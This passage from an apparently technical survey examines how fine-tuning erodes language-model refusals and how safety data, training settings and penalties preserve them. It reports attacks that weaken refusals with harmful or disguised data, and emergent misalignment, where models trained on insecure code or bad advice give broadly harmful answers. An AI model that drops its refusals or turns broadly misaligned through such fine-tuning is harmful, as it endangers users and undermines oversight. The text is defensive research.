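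AdvBench and HEx-PHI are smaller and serve mainly as tests. AdvBench, from a 2023 study of jailbreaks, has 520 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer. It includes no refusals, so a developer who trains on it has to supply them. HEx-PHI contains only prompts. Qi and colleagues originally tested with 330 of them, but later papers use 300, possibly because one category of 30 was removed.

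No single newer collection has replaced these six. PKU-SafeRLHF is the direct successor to BeaverTails, but *Safety Anchor* (2026) still used BeaverTails. Other recent work, such as *GR-SAP* and *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, generates prompts or responses for a particular model.

### Keeping training and test prompts apart

A test set needs prompts and a reliable way to judge the responses, while a training set also needs good target responses. Experiments on harmful fine-tuning use harmful examples in the simulated customer's data, the defence and the final test. Huang and colleagues recommend using different examples for each. A defence developed using the customer's harmful examples or the test prompts will appear more effective than it is.

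Researchers often don't keep training and test prompts separate. *RefusalGuard* uses AdvBench as a test, but SafeHold takes its eight training prompts from it, and *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* uses 450 of its prompts to estimate a refusal direction, which would leave only 70 unused prompts for testing. *Learning to Stay Safe* apparently trained and tested on the same 300 prompts from HEx-PHI.

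Datasets with different names can contain the same questions, because many share a source. Most BeaverTails questions come from Anthropic's red-team data. WildGuardMix includes prompts from the same data, along with the subsets used in Aegis and in the safety examples of Bianchi and colleagues. A developer who trains on BeaverTails and tests on prompts from the WildGuardMix training data may therefore be testing on some of the same questions. The WildGuardMix test set avoids this overlap because its prompts come only from the generated part of the dataset. Rao and colleagues had three people label each test example, dropped examples without a majority label, and checked by hand those where GPT-4 disagreed.

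### Compliance-refusal pairs and preference pairs

Some training methods learn from two responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one dispreferred. In *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare two ways to build such data. In both, the preferred response to a harmful prompt is a refusal and the dispreferred one is a harmful answer. They differ only for harmless prompts, where preference data has two helpful responses, with the better one preferred, and compliance-refusal data has a helpful response preferred over a refusal.

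For several training methods, Haldar and colleagues show that the ideal trained model has the form

$$p_{\theta}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;h\!\left(\frac{p_{+}(y\mid x)}{p_{-}(y\mid x)}\right),$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the distributions of preferred and dispreferred responses and $h$ never decreases. Take a harmless prompt that the reference model refuses 20% of the time, let $h$ leave the ratio unchanged, and treat all helpful answers alike. In compliance-refusal data, suppose 95% of preferred responses are helpful and 95% of dispreferred ones are refusals. The ratio is 19 for a helpful answer and 1/19 for a refusal, so the refusal rate falls to about 0.07%. In preference data, suppose 95% of the responses on both sides are helpful. Both ratios are then 1, and the model goes on refusing 20% of the time. Preference data teach the model which helpful answer is better,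 but say almost nothing about whether to help.

Haldar and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, compliance-refusal data separate harmful from harmless prompts at least as well as preference data. To test this, they trained Llama-3.2-1B on both kinds of data with four methods and measured attack success on AdvBench:

| Training method | Preference data (%) | Compliance-refusal data (%) |
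|---|---|---|
| DPO | 8.8 | 6.2 |
| KTO | 32.1 | 13.3 |
| BCO | 9.8 | 4.6 |
| KLDO | 22.1 | 10.8 |

The improvement is consistent, but it was measured on one small model. Every refusal in the data was the same sentence, so the model only had to learn when to produce it. The comparison between the two kinds of data didn't include over-refusal, where the theory most clearly predicts a benefit.

A more practical reason to avoid preference data as a source of refusals is that the preferred response is only the better of the two, and both may be harmful. Anthropic's workers, for example, picked the more harmful of two responses at each turn, but the other may also have been harmful. In BeaverTails, where 55% of labels are "unsafe", about 31% of pairs would contain two unsafe responses if the labels were independent. The true share may be higher, because responses to the same prompt tend to be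 alike. A developer who trained on the preferred responses without checking the safety labels would teach the model some harmful answers.

A cross-entropy penalty doesn't train the model against dispreferred responses, but its dataset can still pair refusals of harmful prompts with helpful answers to similar harmless ones. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* found that this kind of mix reduced over-refusal.

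### Exposure, languages and missing categories

Collecting this material requires people to read it. Ganguli and colleagues consulted trust-and-safety professionals before they began. They warned workers about the content, let them choose topics they could tolerate, and gave reviewers previews so they could skip conversations. Reviewers also shared a chat channel with each other and the research staff. In an optional survey, reviewers reported low levels of negative emotion, though people who disliked the work may have left or not replied.

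The BeaverTails annotators had less choice about how much harmful material they saw, since 70 of them did the work full-time. They earned an estimated 7 to 9 dollars an hour, at least about twice Beijing's minimum wage. Using models to generate and label the data reduces this exposure, but the models' mistakes may then go unnoticed.

The choice of annotators also limits which languages and cultures the data represent. Anthropic's workers all lived in the United States. The BeaverTails annotators worked in English, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators' similar cultural backgrounds may have narrowed the range of views. Translating a dataset wouldn't add local slurs, scams or political disputes, and a request that is ordinary in one country may be illegal in another. The developers of *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* built their own safety data for Brazilian Portuguese.

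Some of the most serious harms are among the rarest in the data. In the sample of Anthropic's conversations that reviewers tagged, child abuse, self-harm, human trafficking and terrorism were all uncommon, while discrimination and hate speech were the most frequent. Letting workers avoid subjects they find distressing protects them, but it probably makes those subjects rarer. BeaverTails reused many of the same prompts and also has few examples in its child-abuse category. Ganguli and colleagues found no attacks that asked for malicious code, although their models had trained partly on Python. A safety set drawn from that data would contain nothing like the coding prompts Tian and colleagues used to test SafeHold.

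Labels may be least reliable on the most dangerous topics. Ganguli and colleagues could not tell whether their workers knew enough about chemistry or weapons to judge if an answer was dangerous or only sounded dangerous. Experts could judge, but a verified dangerous answer is hazardous to store. Methods that learn from harmful answers can't avoid this problem, but a safety set can partly avoid it because it needs only the prompt and a refusal.

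The law also limits what these datasets can contain. Many countries prohibit sexual material about children, sometimes including text, and some restrict instructions for making weapons. Collecting or sharing such examples can therefore be a crime, even when the purpose is to make a model safer.

Publishing the data carries risks. Ganguli and colleagues noted that theirs could be used to train a more harmful model, but released it because they expected the benefit to research to outweigh that risk. Before releasing it, they filtered out possible personal information, after finding a cluster of 916 attacks that tried to extract it. They pointed out that companies have little incentive to share such data, which can embarrass them and reveal weaknesses in their models. A provider that runs fine-tuning for its customers can keep its safety set private. This avoids the risks of publication, but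 outside researchers can't check which harms the set leaves out.

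## How many prompts are needed and how far the protection reaches

Gaps in a safety set matter less if a few prompts can protect against kinds of harm they don't cover. Safety Bottleneck Regularization worked with a single anchor and SafeHold with eight prompts, while the safety training in *Booster* used 5,000 examples. Much of the difference depends on whether the model had already learned to refuse harmful requests.

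### Reviving a refusal and teaching a new one

Suppose a model computes a harm signal for each prompt, about 4 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, and refuses when the signal exceeds a threshold of 2. Fine-tuning then raises the threshold to 5 without changing the signal, so the model answers everything. Training on one harmful prompt and its refusal lowers the threshold until the model refuses that prompt again. Since every harmful prompt has about the same signal, the model then refuses the others too.

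A model without safety training has to learn which of its internal features should lead to a refusal. One refused question about explosives is consistent with refusing harmful requests, refusing chemistry questions or refusing everything. Only more examples, including harmless ones, can rule out the wrong interpretations. Harmless examples also matter when a model is only recovering old refusals, because one harmful prompt can't show whether training has pushed the refusal threshold below 0, so that the model refuses harmless requests too.

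Real models are more complicated, but the classifiers of Tian and colleagues suggest that the harm signal survives fine-tuning. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) report that training on a single safety example after fine-tuning fully restored safety in models that had originally had safety training, however many harmful examples the earlier fine-tuning included. They attribute this to the low-rank structure of the safety gradient, which SPF also relies on.

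Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) make a more direct comparison in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*. They added random safety examples to general instructions and fine-tuned Llama 3 with and without prior safety training. Increasing the safety examples from 50 to 100 lowered harmfulness scores, on a scale from 0 to 4, from 2.09 to 1.80 without prior safety training and from 1.28 to 0.83 with it. The second 50 examples therefore reduced harmfulness more in the model that already had refusals to recover. The comparison has no result for zero examples, so it doesn't show how much the first 50 contributed.

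A small number of prompts doesn't mean a weak penalty, since SafeHold trained on all eight of its prompts at every step.

### Diminishing returns

In their main experiment, Pham and colleagues varied the number of safety examples from 50 to 1,000. The task data were 20,000 Alpaca instructions, and the model was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, apparently without safety training. The safety examples came from the set that Bianchi and colleagues had built. One method drew them at random. Another kept only refusals of harmful prompts and drew equally from each harm category. These are the attack success rates on SALAD-Bench, a large public test set:

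| Safety examples | Random (%) | Balanced refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7 | 46.9 |
| 100 | 38.7 | 31.4 |
| 150 | 27.4 | 20.4 |
| 250 | 14.4 | 11.9 |
| 500 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 6.3 |

Without safety examples, the rate was about 58%. Most of the improvement came from the first 250 examples, and over-refusal on XSTest rose as more were added. Selecting the examples helped most when few were used. By interpolation, 150 balanced refusals worked about as well as 200 random examples. At 1,000 examples, the difference between selected and random examples was within the margin of error.

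(The abstract reports a 41% reduction in harmfulness from 0.05% additional data. The result that matches this figure used 100 examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000.)

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports a much larger reduction in the number of examples needed for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Training on 700 selected examples gave about the same safety as training on the full set of 40,000. Reaching a similar level took 5,616 examples when a safety classifier selected them and 21,566 when they were selected by keyword. The number of prompts needed therefore depends on how they are chosen.

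Adding more prompts also doesn't correct a flaw in the responses. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares safety examples that contain a refusal statement, an explanation of the problem, or both. Models trained only on explanations refused fewer harmless prompts than the others, even as the safety set grew from 256 to 2,048 examples.

### Selecting prompts at a fixed budget

*DataRx* tests whether difficult prompts are more useful than easy ones. The researchers divided harmful prompts from Aegis into those a model already refused and those it answered, and paired all of them with the same refusal. Fine-tuning with the difficult prompts gave lower attack success rates on all three models. The reference model answers these prompts instead of refusing them, so the result partly reflects teaching new refusals. The difficult prompts would not help a penalty that only preserves the reference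 model's behaviour.

The selection method in *DataRx* replaces the yes-or-no division with a score. It measures how much closer the hidden states of a response are to those of typical refusals than to those of typical harmful answers. It then compares the safety example's response with the model's own response to the same prompt, and keeps the examples with the largest gap. The researchers added one safety example for every hundred task examples. These attack success rates are averages over seven benign tasks and three test sets:

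| Safety data | Llama 3 (%) | Qwen2.5 (%) | Mistral (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 19.1 | 78.8 |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2 | 50.1 | 88.3 |
| BeaverTails, balanced refusals | 27.9 | 22.7 | 71.7 |
| BeaverTails, largest gap | 13.7 | 12.3 | 62.4 |
| Aegis, random | 7.5 | 13.8 | 37.8 |
| Aegis, balanced refusals | 6.0 | 5.7 | 32.9 |
| Aegis, largest gap | 4.3 | 4.6 | 30.0 |

The source of the data mattered at least as much as the selection method. Random examples from Aegis did far better than the best BeaverTails examples on two models and nearly as well on the third. Much of the gain on BeaverTails came from keeping only refusals, which both selection methods do. A bad selection method can be worse than none, as when choosing the longest responses in Aegis gave Llama 3 an attack success rate of 53.7%.

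Some of these figures need checking. With largest-gap selection, the reported task accuracies for the two safety datasets are identical to two decimal places on six of the seven tasks, for both Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to match this closely. The attack success rates differ between the datasets, but an error in the accuracies would be a reason for caution about those rates too.

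Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacist*, select data for the safety training that precedes a customer's fine-tuning. They start from pretrained models, so their safety examples have to teach refusals. Their method gives each example a weight and adjusts the weights $w$ to minimise

$$f\big(\theta(w)-\alpha\nabla h(\theta(w))\big).$$

Here $\theta(w)$ is the model after a training step on the weighted safety examples. Subtracting $\alpha\nabla h$ simulates a small step of harmful fine-tuning, and $f$ is the loss on 200 safe responses. Examples that keep safe responses likely after the harmful step receive larger weights, and the method selects the examples with the largest weights.

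The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on GSM8K with harmful shares from 0% to 30%. The harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 responses that the BeaverTails moderation model flags, averaged over those shares:

| Source of the safety examples | All | Random subset | Pharmacist's subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (5,000 of 11,604) | 62.1 | 65.1 | 61.6 |
| RepNoise-Refusal (2,500 of 5,018) | 25.9 | 29.5 | 25.9 |

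In both cases, fewer than half of the examples did as well as the whole set. The source of the examples mattered more than which ones were selected. Using 2,500 random examples from RepNoise-Refusal, a collection of refusals, gave less than half the harmful score of using all 11,604 BeaverTails examples. Changing the source lowered the score by more than 30 points, compared with less than four for choosing examples within a source.

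Pharmacist's advantage over random selection is also fragile. It appeared on all three models Liu and colleagues tested but depended on the simulated step size $\alpha$. With 10% harmful data, Pharmacist scored 61.3 at $\alpha=0.1$, better than the 65.1 for random selection. At $\alpha=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.5$ it scored 65.6 and 65.9, slightly worse than random. Such large changes between neighbouring settings suggest a lot of noise. The 200 safe responses that guide the selection also appear to come from the same project as RepNoise-Refusal, so on BeaverTails the method may partly be finding examples that look like proper refusals. A simple filter for refusals would have been a useful baseline.

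Pharmacist's selection takes 3.87 hours and saves about 1.7 hours each time a developer trains on the smaller set. It therefore saves time overall only if the developer trains at least three models and one selection works for all of them. Liu and colleagues suggest reusing the selected data, but in their own comparison they ran the selection separately for each model.

### Protection in other formats

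A safety set can cover every category of harm and still protect poorly if its prompts don't resemble the ones the model receives. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I do (Safely)*, studied this on tasks with definite answers, such as multiple-choice questions. Their remedy, called Paraphrase, has another language model rewrite the safety examples in the format and style of the customer's data while keeping their content. The fine-tuned model then trains on harmful requests and refusals that look like the task's own examples.

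Researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary task data and on versions of it altered to weaken refusals while still looking harmless. With the altered data, making rewritten safety examples 1% of the training data usually kept the attack success rate on AdvBench below 5%. In the hardest case, the rate stayed at 40% or more with unmodified safety examples, even when they made up half of the data. In an experiment that combined three kinds of altered data, adding unmodified safety examples raised the attack success rate from 7.5% to 27.9%, while adding rewritten ones lowered it to zero.

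The same approach worked on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Without safety data, the attack success rates for three altered datasets were between 28% and 56%. Adding 10% safety data lowered them to 23.9%, 0% and 12.1% with unmodified safety examples, and to zero in all three cases with rewritten ones.

A provider has to repeat the rewriting for every customer, and Paraphrase tended to produce more over-refusal than the alternatives. The refusal rate on 50 harmless XSTest prompts still stayed below the original model's very high rate of 78%.

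Unaltered task data caused no damage on AdvBench, so these experiments provide little evidence about preventing erosion from benign fine-tuning. Eiras and colleagues concluded that ordinary customers were unlikely to make a model harmful by accident. *DataRx* disputes this. Raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.0002 caused much more damage on most tasks, and customers have a reason to choose the higher rate because it usually improved task accuracy. In the same benign setting, rewriting the safety examples lowered the average success rate of attacks on Llama 3 from 59.2% to 20.5% with BeaverTails, but only from 7.5% to 6.1% with Aegis. The rewriting may also have repaired some of the poor responses in BeaverTails.

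### Protection across tasks, languages and categories

Harmful requests can also differ in the task they ask for. In *Multitask Mayhem* (2024), later published as *Multitask-Bench* (2025), Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues tested models on 205 harmful prompts, about 50 each for writing text, writing code, translating and classifying. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 benign examples of summarisation, code, translation or classification. They then added 200 safety examples, either from Bianchi and colleagues' collection, which consists of requests for text, or from their own set, which covers all four kinds of request.

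These are the attack success rates for Llama. Each cell gives the rate without safety data, with text-only safety data and with multitask safety data:

| Fine-tuning task | Harmful code requests (%) | Harmful translation requests (%) | Harmful classification requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 33 → 0 → 0 | 43 → 2 → 0 | 69 → 9 → 2 |
| Code | 90 → 60 → 14 | 100 → 74 → 0 | 91 → 67 → 18 |
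| Translation | 26 → 2 → 0 | 98 → 98 → 35 | 91 → 53 → 0 |
| Classification | 37 → 10 → 0 | 69 → 36 → 0 | 87 → 42 → 16 |

With either safety set, Llama refused every harmful request for text. But after fine-tuning on translation, the text-only data made no difference to harmful translation requests, so testing only requests for text would have missed this failure.

Even before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini answered 92% of the harmful translation requests, and Llama answered 80% of the harmful classification requests. A KL penalty would preserve this behavior, so the models need training examples that teach them to refuse harmful requests in these formats.

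Refusal may not always be the right response here. The translation and classification prompts seem to come mainly from collections of hateful or biased statements, and a content moderator may have good reason to translate or label them. Jan and colleagues checked helpfulness on ordinary task prompts, where the multitask data usually had little effect. For Gemini, though, the share of prompts answered fell by about 12 points after fine-tuning on summarisation or translation. A test with harmless prompts about offensive text would be more informative.

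The customer's task affects protection even when the test prompts stay the same. In *DataRx*, random Aegis examples lowered Mistral's attack success rate from 77.1% to 15.7% after fine-tuning on a commonsense task, but only from 81.9% to 80.7% after code and from 67.5% to 66.7% after translation. One reason may be that refusals can have less weight in the loss when the task's responses are long.

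None of these experiments shows whether refusals learned in one language carry over to another. Jan and colleagues fine-tuned on French-to-English translation, and *DataRx* used translation between English and Chinese, but translation was only a task in both studies. Testing transfer would require a safety set in one language and harmful prompts in another. Until someone runs that test on a given model, good results in English are weak evidence about its behaviour in Portuguese or Hindi.

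Transfer between harm categories looks more promising. SafeHold's eight prompts came from a general list, yet they greatly reduced attack success on malicious coding requests. Pham and colleagues found a modest benefit from balancing categories, which suggests that coverage still matters. Neither experiment measured transfer directly by deliberately leaving a category out of the safety set and then testing on it.

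### Why tests can overstate protection

Liu and colleagues took the safety examples, the customer's harmful examples and the test prompts in their main experiments from BeaverTails, as in the tests of Safety Bottleneck Regularization. A subset that works best on BeaverTails prompts may not work best on prompts from other datasets.

Test prompts that nearly duplicate prompts in the safety set can make the measured attack success rate too low. Suppose that 90 of 300 test prompts are paraphrases of prompts in the safety set, and the model refuses all of them. If it answers 10% of the other 210, or 21 prompts, the measured attack success rate is 7%, although the rate on new prompts is 10%. Evaluators should therefore check for overlap in meaning as well as wording, or use test prompts from an unrelated source.

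Keyword matching, which Du and colleagues used to score ProCon, can hide failures too. Suppose that 70 of 100 responses contain a stock refusal phrase, but 20 of those go on to give harmful advice, and the other 30 responses are all harmful. Keyword matching gives an attack success rate of 30%, but the true rate is 50%. This error is especially likely when the safety set trains the model to use the same phrase that the test counts as a refusal. Keyword matching can also overstate the attack success rate, because it counts a refusal in unfamiliar words as a failure.

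A judge model that reads the whole response is better but still makes mistakes. Jan and colleagues found that their GPT-4o judge agreed with the majority view of three people on 92% to 97% of responses.

Even a perfect judge can't make a small test conclusive. Suppose a model refuses all 300 prompts in a test. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the prompts are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{300}$. The largest failure rate that still has a 5% chance of producing this result satisfies

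$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099.$$

A model with a perfect score on 300 harmful prompts could still fail on up to about 1% of such prompts, at 95% confidence. A service that received a million of them could then answer 10,000. For other test sizes, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts, which gives about 6% for 50 prompts and 0.3% for 1,000. If the 300 prompts are 60 requests, each worded in five similar ways, the limit may be closer to 5%.

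Comparing two defences is even harder. If one has no failures in 300 prompts and the other has three, that is weak evidence that the first is safer, because if they were equally safe, all three failures would still fall on the same defence about a quarter of the time.

The calculation applies only to prompts of the kind tested. Finding no harmful answers to 300 harmful requests for text would not have revealed that Llama answered 98% of harmful translation requests. Reaching the same 1% limit separately for each of the 14 BeaverTails categories would take 4,200 prompts, and testing each category in several languages or formats would multiply that number.

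A safety test result applies only to the model tested. When Pham and colleagues repeated their experiment with ten random draws of 150 safety examples, the average attack success rate had a margin of error of 3.7 points, so the choice of examples alone can change the result noticeably. Customers' data vary far more than those draws. A provider that fine-tunes a separate model for each customer would have to test every model, or test a sample and accept less certainty about the rest.

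## Preserving refusals without harmful prompts

Harmful prompts are costly to collect and unpleasant to read, and any set is incomplete. Several methods therefore keep them out of the training loss. These methods change how fine-tuning updates the weights, penalise changes on the customer's own data, alter the prompts or remove risky examples. Most of them still need harmful material at some other stage.

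### Better training settings

Some of the damage from benign fine-tuning comes from poor training settings. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and Alpaca with settings taken from Qi and colleagues. They then varied the learning rate, batch size, number of batches per update and number of passes through the data. Smaller learning rates and larger batches preserved more refusals, and extra passes made up for the slower learning.

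They compared the best settings with several other methods. Attack success is the share of 520 AdvBench prompts that the model answered, and quality is a GPT-4o rating from 1 to 10 on general instructions:

| Method | Uses safety data | Attack success, Dolly (%) | Quality, Dolly | Attack success, Alpaca (%) | Quality, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | No | 16.0 | 4.5 | 18.5 | 5.0 |
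| Best settings | No | 4.6 | 4.9 | 8.1 | 4.7 |
| Penalty on weight changes | No | 14.4 | 3.8 | 18.5 | 4.1 |
| Moving average of weights | No | 2.7 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| Mixing in safety examples | Yes | 4.8 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 5.0 |
| A-GEM | Yes | 0.6 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 4.2 |

A-GEM, an older method for preventing forgetting, adjusts each update so that it doesn't increase the loss on the safety data, much as SPF does. It was the safest method in this comparison but lowered quality. Good settings alone did about as well as mixing in safety examples.

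Kim and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the loss. When they added random noise to the original model's weights, refusals disappeared well before general quality dropped. Large, noisy updates could therefore destroy refusals without visibly affecting performance on the task.

Better settings reduced attack success on newer models but did not eliminate it. After training on Dolly, it fell from 63.5% to 13.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.0% to 18.3% for Phi-3. The tuned Llama model also answered fewer harmless prompts from a jailbreak test set, 74.8% compared with 80.5%, so part of its safety came from over-refusal. Llama's AdvBench rates rely on matching keywords such as "illegal", which can easily appear in a harmful answer. The default settings, the best settings and the moving average ranked in the same order under GPT-4o's harmfulness ratings.

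The moving average is the method that Kim and colleagues recommend. With $\theta_t$ for the weights after step $t$, they define it as

$$\bar\theta_t=\eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1}+(1-\eta)\,\theta_t.$$

The average starts at the original weights, and they argue that it keeps some of the original model's safety. However, their best results used $\eta=0.25$, which shrinks the original weights' share of the average to about one millionth after ten steps, and training takes hundreds. The formula alone can't keep the model near its starting point, so the code may do something else, such as repeatedly mixing the original weights back in. Attack success was low, at 3.1% on Qwen and 1.5% on Phi, but the code is a better starting point than the formula for reproducing these results.

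### Penalties compared with badly tuned baselines

The work of Kim and colleagues gives reason to distrust many comparisons in this field. If a new penalty lowers attack success from 16% to 4% after benign fine-tuning, but a lower learning rate would have done the same, the experiment gives no reason to use the penalty. Researchers usually try several values of $\lambda$ for their own method but run plain fine-tuning only once, with settings copied from an earlier paper. A fair test would search the settings of plain fine-tuning just as thoroughly and compare the two methods at equal task performance.

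For example, the learning-rate warm-up used by Qi and colleagues gave nearly all the protection of their full method in fine-tuning on benign dialogue summaries, but warm-up alone gave no protection in fine-tuning on harmful data.

This objection applies less to results on harmful data, because the customer's examples directly reward harmful answers. Researchers tested one penalty, Safety Bottleneck Regularization, only on data with harmful examples, so a badly tuned baseline probably explains little of its benefit.

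The choice of benign dataset matters too. With the default settings, Kim and colleagues found no successful attacks after training on 15,000 examples from Orca, so a penalty tested under those conditions could not have reduced the number of successful attacks.

### AsFT: a penalty on the direction of weight changes

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, penalise weight changes according to their direction. They subtract the weights of the pretrained model from those of its safety-trained version and call the difference $d$ the alignment direction. When they moved the weights of a safety-trained model along $d$, it stayed safe over a long distance. When they moved them in the direction that harmful fine-tuning takes, safety broke down quickly. AsFT therefore leaves movement along $d$ free and adds a penalty on the rest:

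$$\lambda\,\big\lVert\,(I-C)\,\Delta W\,\big\rVert^2,\qquad C=d\,(d^\top d)^{-1}d^\top.$$

$\Delta W$ is the change LoRA makes to a weight matrix, and $C$ keeps the part of that change along $d$. In two dimensions, if $d$ points along the first axis and the change is $(3,1)$, the penalty is $\lambda$ times 1.

The method requires the pretrained weights but no harmful prompts. The difference $d$ also contains everything else the developer taught the model after pretraining, such as how to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

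Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples of AG News, the news-classification task, with various shares of harmful data. The harmful score is the percentage of responses that a safety classifier flags:

| Harmful share of the data | Plain fine-tuning | Mixing in safety examples | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 16.4 | 15.6 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 17.6 | 16.8 | 4.0 |
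| 15% | 24.4 | 25.6 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 46.8 | 21.2 | 6.0 |

Average task accuracy was between 83% and 84% for all three. Safe LoRA, an earlier method that uses the same alignment direction to correct the weights after training, had an average harmful score of 6.8 and an accuracy of 81.0%, compared with 4.1 and 83.8% for AsFT. These results on harmful data are strong, but plain fine-tuning on clean data did almost no damage, so the experiment can't show whether AsFT helps with benign fine-tuning.

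It's much less clear that the direction $d$ is what matters. Yang and colleagues measured a cosine of about 0.0006 between $d$ and the weight changes from harmful fine-tuning, and about 0.0085 between $d$ and random changes, so both are almost at right angles to $d$. If the program treats $d$ as one long vector, the penalty covers more than 99.99% of the squared length of either change. AsFT would then be nearly the same as a penalty on total weight change, which barely helped in the experiments of Kim and colleagues and failed in those of *Safety Anchor*.

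If the program instead treats $d$ as a matrix, as the formula suggests, and that matrix is square and invertible, then $C$ is the identity and the penalty is always zero. The code presumably computes something else. Comparing the method with an ordinary weight penalty of the same strength would show how much the alignment direction adds.

### Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can change more than refusals. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they trained models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful or bigoted answers to everyday questions unrelated to code.

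Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, looked for ways to prevent this in a fine-tuning service. They compared five interventions:

- A KL penalty between the tuned model and the reference model, computed on the customer's own data with $\lambda=0.1$.
- LDIFS, a feature-distance penalty. It takes the hidden states at every fifth layer and every token of the customer's data, and penalises their squared distance from those of the reference model.
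- Persona vectors. The program adds an "evil" direction to the hidden states during training and removes it afterwards. With the direction already supplied, training has less reason to push the weights towards it.
- Inoculation prompting, which has the same aim but uses words. During training, a system prompt tells the model that it is a malicious assistant.
- Interleaving, which mixes in ordinary instructions and answers from the harmless part of WildGuardMix, amounting to 5% of the customer's data.

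The simulated customers' data came from four datasets, one of insecure code and three of subtly bad legal, medical and security advice. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on 5,400 examples from each. They asked each model 24 general questions, and GPT-4o-mini rated every response from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. A response counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and as incoherent if it scored below 50 for coherence.

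They also measured how often the model gave bad advice or insecure code on held-out questions from the customer's own field. They wanted this number to stay high, because it shows whether an intervention still lets the model learn what its training data teach. These are averages over the four datasets:

| Intervention | Broad misalignment (%) | Incoherent responses (%) | Narrow behaviour learned (%) |
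|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
| Persona vectors | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
| Interleaving, selected examples | 2.3 | 17.0 | 36.4 |
| Interleaving, selected examples without refusals | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |

Kaczér and colleagues prefer the last method because it nearly eliminated broad misalignment and still let the model learn the narrow behaviour. A provider that also wants to block bad medical advice might reasonably prefer persona vectors or the KL penalty.

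The ranking also changed with model size. On Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, broad misalignment averaged 30.3% without an intervention, 0.6% with persona vectors, 2.8% with the KL penalty and 4.5% with selected examples. Random examples averaged 5.2%, but did slightly better than selected ones on legal and security advice. The selected examples had a clearer advantage when the added examples amounted to 50% of the customer's data, with misalignment at 0.3%, compared with 1.0% for random examples. All figures come from single runs.

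LDIFS made no difference at any weight from 0.01 to 1. It also left the narrow behaviour unchanged, which suggests that the penalty was too weak to constrain the model. Safety Bottleneck Regularization penalises a similar squared distance, but only at the last layer and on harmful prompts, and it needed a weight of at least 10 to work. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out feature-distance penalties.

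Raising the KL penalty's weight $\lambda$ from 0.03 to 0.1 and then 0.3 lowered broad misalignment from 10.7% to 1.7% and then to almost zero, but it also reduced the narrow behaviour from 34.4% to 19.3% and then 4.5%. No weight reduced broad misalignment without also reducing the narrow behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues also cite earlier work in which misalignment returned after a little further training without the penalty.

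### Why the KL penalty blocked an arithmetic task

To test whether the interventions hold back legitimate learning, Kaczér and colleagues built OpSwap, a set of arithmetic problems in which the signs change meaning. In the first of its three altered versions, plus and times swap meanings, so $(4+2)\times(4\div2)-2$ equals 8 instead of 10. After plain fine-tuning, the model solved 30.0%, 34.3% and 37.7% of the problems in the three versions. With the KL penalty, it solved 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as before training. None of the other interventions reduced accuracy by much.

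The task loss and the penalty conflict because they apply to the same prompts. The reference model assigns almost all its probability to the answer 10, but the answer in the customer's data is 8, so the penalty counts every step towards 8 as a departure from safe behaviour. A KL penalty on a separate safety set would avoid this conflict because that set contains no arithmetic.

Even so, a weight of 0.1 seems too small to block the task completely. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the reference model gives the new one a probability of 0.001. If $q$ is the tuned model's probability for the new answer, the loss $-\ln q+0.1\,\mathrm{KL}$ is lowest at $q=0.97$ with one direction of the KL divergence and $q=0.91$ with the other. With a weight of 3, the best values would be 0.08 and 0.25, respectively. The effective weight could be that large if the program sums the KL term over a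 thirty-token answer but averages the task loss. A smaller weight might therefore let the model learn OpSwap, though it would also protect less against misalignment.

The KL penalty caused no such problem on FoQA, a set of reading-comprehension questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The model scored 0% before fine-tuning, 41.6% after plain fine-tuning, and 44.6% after fine-tuning with the KL penalty. The answers are passages copied from the given text, so the reference model may already have assigned them fairly high probability and failed only on the required format. How much the penalty hinders learning seems to depend on how improbable the right answers are under the reference model, rather than on its initial score.

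### Why the best examples contained no refusals

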